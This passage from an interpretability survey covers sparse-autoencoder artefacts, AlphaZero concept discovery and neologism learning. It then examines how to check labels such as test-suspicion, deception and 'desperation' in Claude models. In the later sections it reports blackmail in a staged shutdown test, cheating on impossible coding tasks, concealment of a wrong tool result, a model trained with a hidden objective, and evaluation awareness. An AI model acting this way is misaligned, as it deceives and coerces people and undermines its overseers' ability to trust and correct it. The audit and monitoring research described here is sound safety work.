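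Regularities that people have missed are much harder to recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with a move now known as move 37. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the move reflected a general idea that people still don't understand. A single move can't show that such an idea exists, because it might be good only in that position.

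### Features with no content of their own

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives a clear example of an artefact. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens, often regardless of the text's content. They make the model's attention heads focus on those tokens. They are so large that a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models.

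That direction is real, and the models use it, but an SAE can split it into features in infinitely many ways. Suppose the component to rebuild is (10, 0). One feature along (1, 0) with strength 10 rebuilds it exactly. Two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 6.25, also rebuild it exactly because their second entries cancel. If training limits only the number of active features, both solutions can be equally good, and the random starting values determine which one the SAE learns.

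Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model from different random starts, then ranked the features by how much the model's prediction error rose when they removed each one. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The ranking was also misleading, because removing a feature can leave part of another uncancelled. In the example, removing one of the two features leaves (5, −3.75) instead of (10, 0). In four models, uncancelled parts like this accounted for 88–100% of the rise in error. A researcher who labelled the top-ranked features first would mostly be trying to interpret arbitrary pieces.

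Roughly half of ordinary features don't reappear, so a feature's failure to reappear doesn't by itself prove that it is an artefact. Better evidence comes from Delisle and Tan's repair, which removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back afterwards. When they applied it, the share of top features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Labels for the most important features in Pythia-1.4B also became better at predicting when the features were active. Their AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.73 with one pair of labelling and scoring models, and from 0.67 to 0.74 when the two models swapped roles. However, label scores fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

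### What the dictionary leaves out

The same dominant direction can hide how much of an activation an SAE fails to rebuild. If w is the direction's share of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

error outside the direction ≈ total error / (1 − w)

where each error is a fraction of the variance in question. With w = 0.99, an SAE that misses only 0.2% of the total variance misses about 20% of everything else. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across their models, the SAEs missed 12–33%. The distortion is small in some published dictionaries, partly because their developers rescaled the activations first.

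Nobody can label a concept that the SAE's dictionary doesn't contain, but words may still exist for what is missing. These SAEs were small, with only four times as many features as the activation has entries, so they probably lacked many rare concepts that have ordinary names. Curved codes, like those for numbers, are also hard to rebuild from a few straight directions. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which much of the SAE error was linearly predictable from the activation, so the error isn't simply noise.

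### Outside the word directions

According to press reports, less than a tenth of the activity in Claude lies along the directions that the Jacobian lens ties to words. There are more of these word directions than dimensions, so enough of them could rebuild any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore stopped adding word directions to their reconstruction when the next one helped less than a random direction would, typically after about 25. From the variance these directions explained, they subtracted the variance explained by the same number of random directions. The difference was never more than 10%.

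This share measures size, which can be misleading. If Claude also has a dominant direction like the one Delisle and Tan describe, and the calculation includes it, that alone could keep the share low. A second measurement is less affected by this problem. For each of many concepts, the researchers took the activation after a request to talk about it and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts, which should cancel anything the activations have in common. The word directions still accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the result. But as with hidden steps, this small part mattered most when the model had to name something. When the model silently chose an item and then named it, swapping the word part for another item's brought the new item into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainder.

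To find out what the remainder contains, Gurnee and colleagues used SAE features. They calculated each feature's score s for every token in the vocabulary and measured how sharply the scores peaked:

κ = average of ((s − s̄)/σ)⁴ − 3

Here s̄ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation. Scores that follow a bell curve give a κ of 0. If 20 of 100,000 tokens score 15 standard deviations above the rest, κ is about 9. A feature for numerical limits had a κ of 20.9, and its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages. The page-range feature had a κ of 0.5, and its top tokens had nothing to do with page ranges. At most about 15% of the features were closely tied to a few words without simply predicting the next token. The features with the lowest κ mostly tracked grammar and formatting.

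The researchers also tested which abilities depend on the word directions. At every token, they removed the ten strongest from a band of layers, except for words that the model was about to produce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before on five of 14 tasks:

- multiple-choice knowledge questions
- finding the odd one out
- extracting an answer from a passage
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

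The model fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on seven other tasks, including translation, summarising, analogies and questions with a hidden step. The last two tasks used the same mathematics problems, and the model did much better when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. The surviving abilities may still use word directions to some extent, because ten is fewer than half of those typically active.

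In this research, a direction is "not verbalizable" if it is not closely tied to words the model tends to produce, though people may still be able to describe it. When Claude continued a story in the past tense, it chose the right verb forms, but "past" never appeared in the lens readout. The researchers still found a direction for tense by comparing past and present sentences. Even after they removed the part of that direction tied to words, past-tense sentences shifted the reading by about six standard deviations. When they asked Claude when the story took place, "past" appeared in the readout, so whether a concept is verbalizable can also depend on the task.

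### Chess ideas taught by example

The best evidence for a regularity that people had missed comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in its network, but human concepts may not cover everything such networks learn. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another strong chess network. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from early layers, but only 50–65% from deeper ones. The deeper layers may use different concepts, or they may store the same ones in a form that is harder to read.

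Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero had and humans lacked. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers took positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. For each position they recorded the activations z⁺ along the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and z⁻ along a worse one. They then looked for the vector v that minimises

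|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

while satisfying v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the two continuations. (The condition also needs a minimum gap, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.) Suppose the activations at two successive steps are (3, 1) and (2, 4) in the preferred continuation, and (1, 1) and (1, 5) in the worse one. The vector (1, 0) qualifies, because it gives 3 against 1 and then 2 against 1. The vector (0, 1) fails at the second step, where it gives 4 against 5. Nobody has to name a concept at any point.

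Most of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they collected other positions that met the same conditions for v. They looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. It learned faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the remaining ones, they calculated

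novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

where each error measures how badly a set of directions taken from those games rebuilds v. They kept a concept only if the difference was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1%. This is a weak test of whether a concept is new to humans. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games in the first place, which gives those games an advantage, and grandmasters may know ideas that they seldom play.

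Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts without ever seeing labels for them. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
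| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The gain is still larger than chance would usually produce.

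It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. They may simply have become more willing to consider strange-looking moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have tested this, just as random positions served as a control for the earlier version of AlphaZero.

One of the puzzles shows why the concepts are hard to name. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking a pawn advance, and then retreated to e3. The pawn advance exposed the enemy king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes. That description would fit much good chess, and they admit that what the puzzles have in common isn't obvious. Yet the grandmaster solved none of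 the concept's first four puzzles but, after studying them, solved two of four new ones.

### Training a new word

Researchers can also create a word for a concept, a method called neologism learning. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) added a new token to the vocabulary of the small language model Gemma-3-4B. The token filled the gap in prompts such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer". Each prompt came with one answer that had the desired property, such as flattery, and one ordinary answer. Training adjusted only the new token's input vector, to make the desired answer more likely, both in itself and relative to the ordinary one. Because the rest of the model stayed fixed, the vector can work only through computations the model already performs.

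They then asked the model for synonyms of the new word and put twelve open questions to it about what the word meant. A stronger model condensed the answers to the questions into an instruction. To test a synonym or an instruction, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

A value above 100% means that the effect was stronger than in the training examples.

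| Property | New word | Instruction from the model's answers | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |

On average, the instructions worked nearly as well as the new words (83% against 92%), even though the model had never seen a definition. But a description that produces the right effect may still be wrong about the concept. The instruction for wrong answers called for random words, strings of characters and spelling mistakes. These would certainly make an answer wrong, but the training answers were presumably more coherent, because they came from a strong language model asked to answer incorrectly. The stronger model may also have inferred some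 properties from how Gemma wrote its replies, not from what it wrote about the new word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like".

Some synonyms worked even though people would see no connection in meaning. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, it gave little more than a list of ingredients and the word "Repeat". The same request cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4, so the association isn't limited to one model.

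Some odd synonyms may come from the new word's starting point rather than from what it learned. The vector for flattery started as a copy of the vector for "single", and its synonyms included "unique" and "unmatched". The one for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "precise" and "exact". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a later summary of the work, also says that nobody knows under what conditions models can describe their new words.

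Most of these properties already had names. One exception was "likely", which Hewitt and colleagues used for an answer that Gemini gives a higher probability than a reference answer. A new word for this property succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. When they asked for answers that were short, contained numbers and were "likely", the new words scored 0.48 on a combined measure and the examples scored 0.39. New words can therefore convey a property that is hard to learn from a few examples, and they can be combined to some extent.

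### Is the existing vocabulary enough?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that understanding AI will require many new words. Their argument has four premises:

1. Humans and AI systems divide the world into different concepts.
2. To understand or control a system, people need to refer to its concepts and convey their own.
3. A familiar word suggests that the system's concept matches the human one, when the two may only overlap.
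4. Describing a concept in full every time is cumbersome, and long descriptions don't combine easily with other words.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume their first premise instead of proving it, and the chess study supports it only modestly. Their third premise is more secure. Researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of reviews and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give it a new name to remind readers that its concept probably differs from the human one. Such a reminder would have been useful for the many labels that later turned out to be too broad or too narrow.

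People can combine existing words into longer descriptions, so a new concept may not need a new word. We often learn something new without coining a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that any concept may have such a description, but they compare relying on descriptions to living without the word "house". We would have to spell out the meaning each time and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

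This concession considerably weakens their conclusion. If a long description exists, existing words are sufficient, if inconvenient, and people can introduce a short name once they know the description. A new name also explains nothing by itself. Every SAE feature already has a unique number that people can use to refer to it, but the number doesn't help anyone understand the feature. The neologism experiments mostly support the reply too, since ordinary English instructions reproduced most of the new words' effects. The chess concepts are the best evidence for the other side, because the available descriptions are too vague to pick out the right moves, though people may still find a better description.

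### Describing a direction without naming it

A set of examples can describe a direction if it also includes close cases in which the direction is inactive. Someone who has studied the set should be able to classify new cases, as the grandmasters tried to do. A formula can also replace a word, as in the definition of "likely" or the curve that tracks how many characters a line contains. It should predict the activation on new inputs. Researchers can also describe a direction by what changes when they remove or strengthen it.

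Researchers can check these kinds of description against one another. For example, the chess concept is currently described through examples, but researchers could also remove the component along v while AlphaZero analyzes the bishop puzzle and see whether it now moves straight to e3. If the same edit also made it miss the key move in new puzzles for this concept, but did not change its play in other positions, that would be good evidence that v represents a single idea, even if nobody ever found a word for it.

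## How can a label for a belief or a motive be checked?

Researchers can check the label "apology" by looking for an apology in the text, but they can't check "suspects a test", "desperation" or "deception" this way. These labels matter most in safety audits when the model's output shows no sign of the belief or motive. Since researchers can't observe a belief or motive directly, they have to work out what else should be true if the label is right, and test that.

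### Grading the evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a scheme that separates four claims a researcher might make and grades the evidence for each. They wrote it for SAE features, but it works just as well for probes and verbalizers.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description: the label fits | Selected examples match it | It predicts activity on new examples, both positive and negative | It survives close counterexamples and separates the feature from similar ones |
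| Prediction: the reading forecasts something | Correlation on the training data | Accuracy on new data, compared with a baseline | It carries over to other data, is calibrated, and isn't due to a confound |
| Mechanism: the model uses it | Activity alongside the behaviour, or edits without controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Changes in the input's meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other routes agree |
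| Control: it helps steer the model | A few successful examples | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | It beats equally tuned alternatives and is robust and lasting |

The grades apply to one claim in one setting, not to a whole paper, and good evidence for one claim doesn't establish another.

### Does the model suspect a test?

Developers often test a model by staging a situation in which it could misbehave. If the model recognises the staging, it may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test but didn't say so. In one test, the model learned that an engineer named Kyle would shut it down and that Kyle was having an affair. Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But one of the verbalizer's descriptions read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed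 to manipulate me".

Verbalizers often produce false descriptions, so a single sentence like this is weak evidence. The researchers therefore took 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses, obtained a description at each one, and used a language model to judge whether each description referred to a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the judge's on 97%. The judge therefore classified the descriptions accurately, but this doesn't show that the descriptions were true.

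Flagging a transcript when even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test also magnifies small error rates. If 1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, independently, the measure would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of ordinary transcripts. The researchers needed to know how often it flagged real traffic, and whether the share of flagged transcripts rose and fell when the model had more or less reason to suspect a test. They tried three manipulations.

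One test compared 16 evaluations with real conversations. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and this 4% was treated as the approximate background rate. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.

In a steering test, researchers computed a direction from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the measure and subtracting the direction lowered it.

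Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

Each manipulation has a weakness. The background rate is based on two cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from real traffic. Both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations, which suggests that the measure can respond to the topic of testing rather than to a belief about being tested. Some descriptions of benchmark questions also named the benchmark, but a model could recognise a familiar format without representing the current conversation as a test. The steering result shows that the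 verbalizer can detect the idea of a test when researchers add it, but not that the idea was there before. The realistic prompts are the best of the three manipulations because they keep the task the same, but they also remove the benchmark's format.

Together, the results are moderate evidence for the description. They support comparisons, such as a claim that one version of a test arouses less suspicion than another, but not statements such as "the model believes with 20% confidence that this is a test", or even "the model suspects a test in 20% of cases". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this too, and note that flagging on one description out of 50 was arbitrary.

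The measure can also underestimate how often the model suspects a test. On the blackmail test, the model's responses included statements of suspicion more often than the measure detected suspicion. These statements took up a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss them. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the statements didn't mention a test, so sampling more tokens wouldn't fully solve the problem.

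*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the later model Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures that suggest a similar gap. An analysis of the model's internals found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts, but clear signs in only 6.8% of turns. The model expressed this suspicion in 1.1% of turns, and the internal analysis clearly detected it in only about a quarter of those. A low reading from the internal analysis is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test.

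### A second instrument and an ablation

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeats the three manipulations on Opus 4.6 with the Jacobian lens. The score was the average log-probability that the lens gave to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. It rose and fell with steering on all six evaluations tested. More realistic prompts lowered it on all 11 evaluations tested, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. The score also distinguished positions the verbalizer had flagged from unflagged ones, with an AUROC of 0.85.

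This makes it less likely that the suspicion is an artifact of the verbalizer. But both methods use the same activations, and both could respond to the topic of testing or to an artificial style of writing, so their agreement doesn't show that either one measures belief.

In an ablation on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers removed the directions for about 30 words, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", from the model's middle and later layers during the blackmail test. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. This is moderate evidence that recognising the test helped to prevent blackmail. Other factors also mattered, because the model still refused in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds. Removing an equal number of unrelated word directions would show how much of the rise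 came from general disruption. The result doesn't show that the verbalizer's measure tracks the same cause in Opus 4.6.

### Russian replies to English prompts

A label can also be useful by leading researchers to something they can observe. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied entirely in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker even before it reached the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

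Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in four other transcripts, where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the reply and almost never mentioned the others. The researchers therefore suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess the original language from small clues. They searched the training data and found such examples.

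The discovery is good evidence about where the behaviour came from, and it doesn't depend on interpreting the activations, but it is weaker evidence for the exact label. Faulty examples could teach a model to represent "this user is Russian" or, just as easily, "the reply will be in Russian". A test is to have an English speaker ask for a Russian translation, since only the second representation should then be active.

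The timing is also uncertain. An auditing agent using the Jacobian lens found no words specific to Russian before "vodka" and concluded that the model had no Russian-specific representation there. But the lens may have missed such a representation because it was applied to only one layer. The champagne test doesn't settle the timing either, because it shows only that the model didn't need the word "vodka" to answer in Russian.

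### A wrong sum and the word "deception"

In another audit of Opus 4.6, researchers asked the model for the answer to a sum and rigged its calculator to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. It had been told to report results accurately, but also that the user couldn't see the tool's output.

The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. If the model had planned to mislead the user, earlier descriptions might have mentioned deception too. Instead, they indicated that the model had already calculated 491 by itself. To check this, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem. When the model answered, it drew on both its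 own result and the calculator's, but more strongly on its own.

The graph supports a more ordinary explanation, in which the model relied on its own arithmetic over the tool's result. By the survey's standards, "deception" being active alongside the behaviour is only weak evidence that it played a role in the mechanism. However, the graph explains why the model gave 491 but not why it did not mention 492. The model may still have represented the omission internally, which is how the researchers interpret the late mentions of deception.

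In what seems to be the same scenario, the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" when the model called the tool and "secret" just after the wrong result came back. "Hiding" appeared before there was anything to hide, and the researchers attribute it to the instruction that tool calls were private. "Secret" could have the same source. Running the scenario again without the instruction would test this. If both words disappeared but the model still didn't mention the wrong result, the words would have reflected the prompt rather than a motive to conceal the result.

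### An audit with a planted motive

These cases are all difficult because nobody knows the right answer. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by training a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study supposedly found that reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

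Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out why the model behaved oddly. The agents had to discover that the model had learned about its habits as known biases of reward models, not just notice the chocolate. The researchers trained an SAE and a verbalizer on general text without the invented documents, then compared agents with different tools.

SAE feature labels described single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. Access to the SAE didn't reliably help the agents succeed. Agents with the verbalizer could identify the shared cause even when they couldn't search the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

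SAEs may still be able to represent such an idea. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents. The verbalizer also had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned from the documents. The choice of layer mattered too, since verbalizers trained on a later layer named individual habits but not their common cause. The scoring rules counted internal evidence, including descriptions in which the model labelled its own behaviour as a reward-model bias, so the scoring partly relied on such descriptions being trustworthy. Trusting them is more reasonable here than elsewhere because the researchers knew what they had planted.

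With the Jacobian lens, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a control version of the model without the planted objective, so the difference must come from the special training. But a model trained on many documents about reward-model bias might represent the subject without being motivated by it. Removing the directions for "reward" and "bias" and checking whether the model still put chocolate in the recipes would test whether the label describes a motive.

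### Emotion words

"Desperation" is harder still, because nobody planted it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, with instructions never to use the word or a direct synonym. The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token on, and calculated

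v = (I − P)(μ_emotion − μ)

Here μ_emotion is the average for one emotion, μ is the average over all the emotions, and I is the identity matrix. P projects a vector onto the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, and the formula removes that projection.

To check that the directions didn't just respond to emotional words, the researchers varied a single number in a message. In it, a user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol. The rest of the cheerful wording is identical, but in later layers the "terrified" direction gave a higher reading for the dangerous dose. This is the kind of close counterexample the survey recommends, and it makes the evidence for the description fairly strong.

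They also tested whether the directions influence choices. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, then rated each activity from these choices, the way chess players are rated from their games. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly (0.85) with how well the direction's readings without steering had predicted the model's preferences.

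Steering strongly affected misbehaviour in tests. In one variant of the blackmail test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs without steering. Adding a "desperate" vector 5% as long as a typical activation raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. In programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

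Steering towards other emotions had different results, which makes it less likely that any large change would have had the same effect. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect wasn't simply due to negative feeling. Steering towards anger increased blackmail up to a point, but stronger steering reduced it because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. These specific effects of targeted edits are moderate evidence for a mechanism.

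Even so, the evidence doesn't show that the model is desperate. The directions tracked whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, and they worked the same way whether the emotion was the user's, a fictional character's or the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. The probe did well on similar dialogues, but the ordinary text that activated it most strongly had little to do with emotion. They therefore use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and produced by representations of emotion concepts, and they don't claim that the model feels anything.

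### Emotion or situation?

Some critics think even "functional emotion" is too strong a label. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that emotions have two functions in people and animals: interpreting a situation, and reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation in response. They find the evidence for the second function mixed, because the directions change Claude's output without this wider reorganisation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) warns that researchers often confuse what an emotion does with what it feels like.

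Sofroniew and colleagues reply that a transformer can look back at earlier tokens at any point, so it may not need a lasting state to behave consistently. They also reject the view that the directions are "just" part of simulating a character, because the model does its work by playing an assistant character, and whatever shapes that character shapes its actions. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* also says monitoring such states has practical value, but calls it debatable whether they reveal anything about biological brains. These replies justify studying the directions, but they don't show that emotion words are the best labels for them.

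In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) suggests that the "desperate" direction might instead track a situation, such as having few options left, that people describe in emotional language. Suppose a model represents "few options left" along (1, 0) and "desperation" along (0, 1), and only the first makes it more likely to cheat. Stories about desperate people usually contain both, so the direction computed from them is (1, 1). Steering along it would increase cheating, but only because of the "few options left" component.

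Peiris points to several findings that fit this better. When Sonnet 4.5 cheated under steering towards "desperate", its text showed no clear sign of emotion. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely and directions for negative ones made them less likely, which seems to conflict with the idea that desperation leads to cheating. After the model failed to prove an unprovable statement and wrote a wrong proof instead, the "satisfied" direction became more active.

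None of these is decisive. Desperate people can act calmly, different negative emotions can have different effects, and someone who wrongly thinks a proof is correct will also feel satisfied. Peiris objects that explaining each case by a different emotion makes the theory hard to refute. That is fair, but "situation" is at least as flexible a term.

The choice of label matters for monitoring because, if the "desperate" direction tracks only part of a situation, a monitor for desperation could miss misbehaviour that people don't associate with strong emotion. Peiris therefore proposes applying the emotion directions to episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic's published analysis of those episodes used SAE features and a verbalizer, but didn't report emotion readings. If the emotion readings stayed flat while features for concealment were active, a monitor that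 relied on them would have missed the concealment. That result still wouldn't show what the "desperate" direction represents in the blackmail and programming tests.

A balanced contrast set would test that more directly. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same 100 topics for every emotion, which balances the starting point of the stories but not the plot. If the topic is a tenant who receives an eviction notice, a story about desperation will probably leave the tenant with fewer options than a story about calm. Researchers could write some stories in which calm and desperate characters have equally few options, and others in which both have many. This would give separate directions for the emotion and the situation, much as balancing plain and negated statements separated truth from negation. Steering with each in the blackmail test would then show which has the larger effect.
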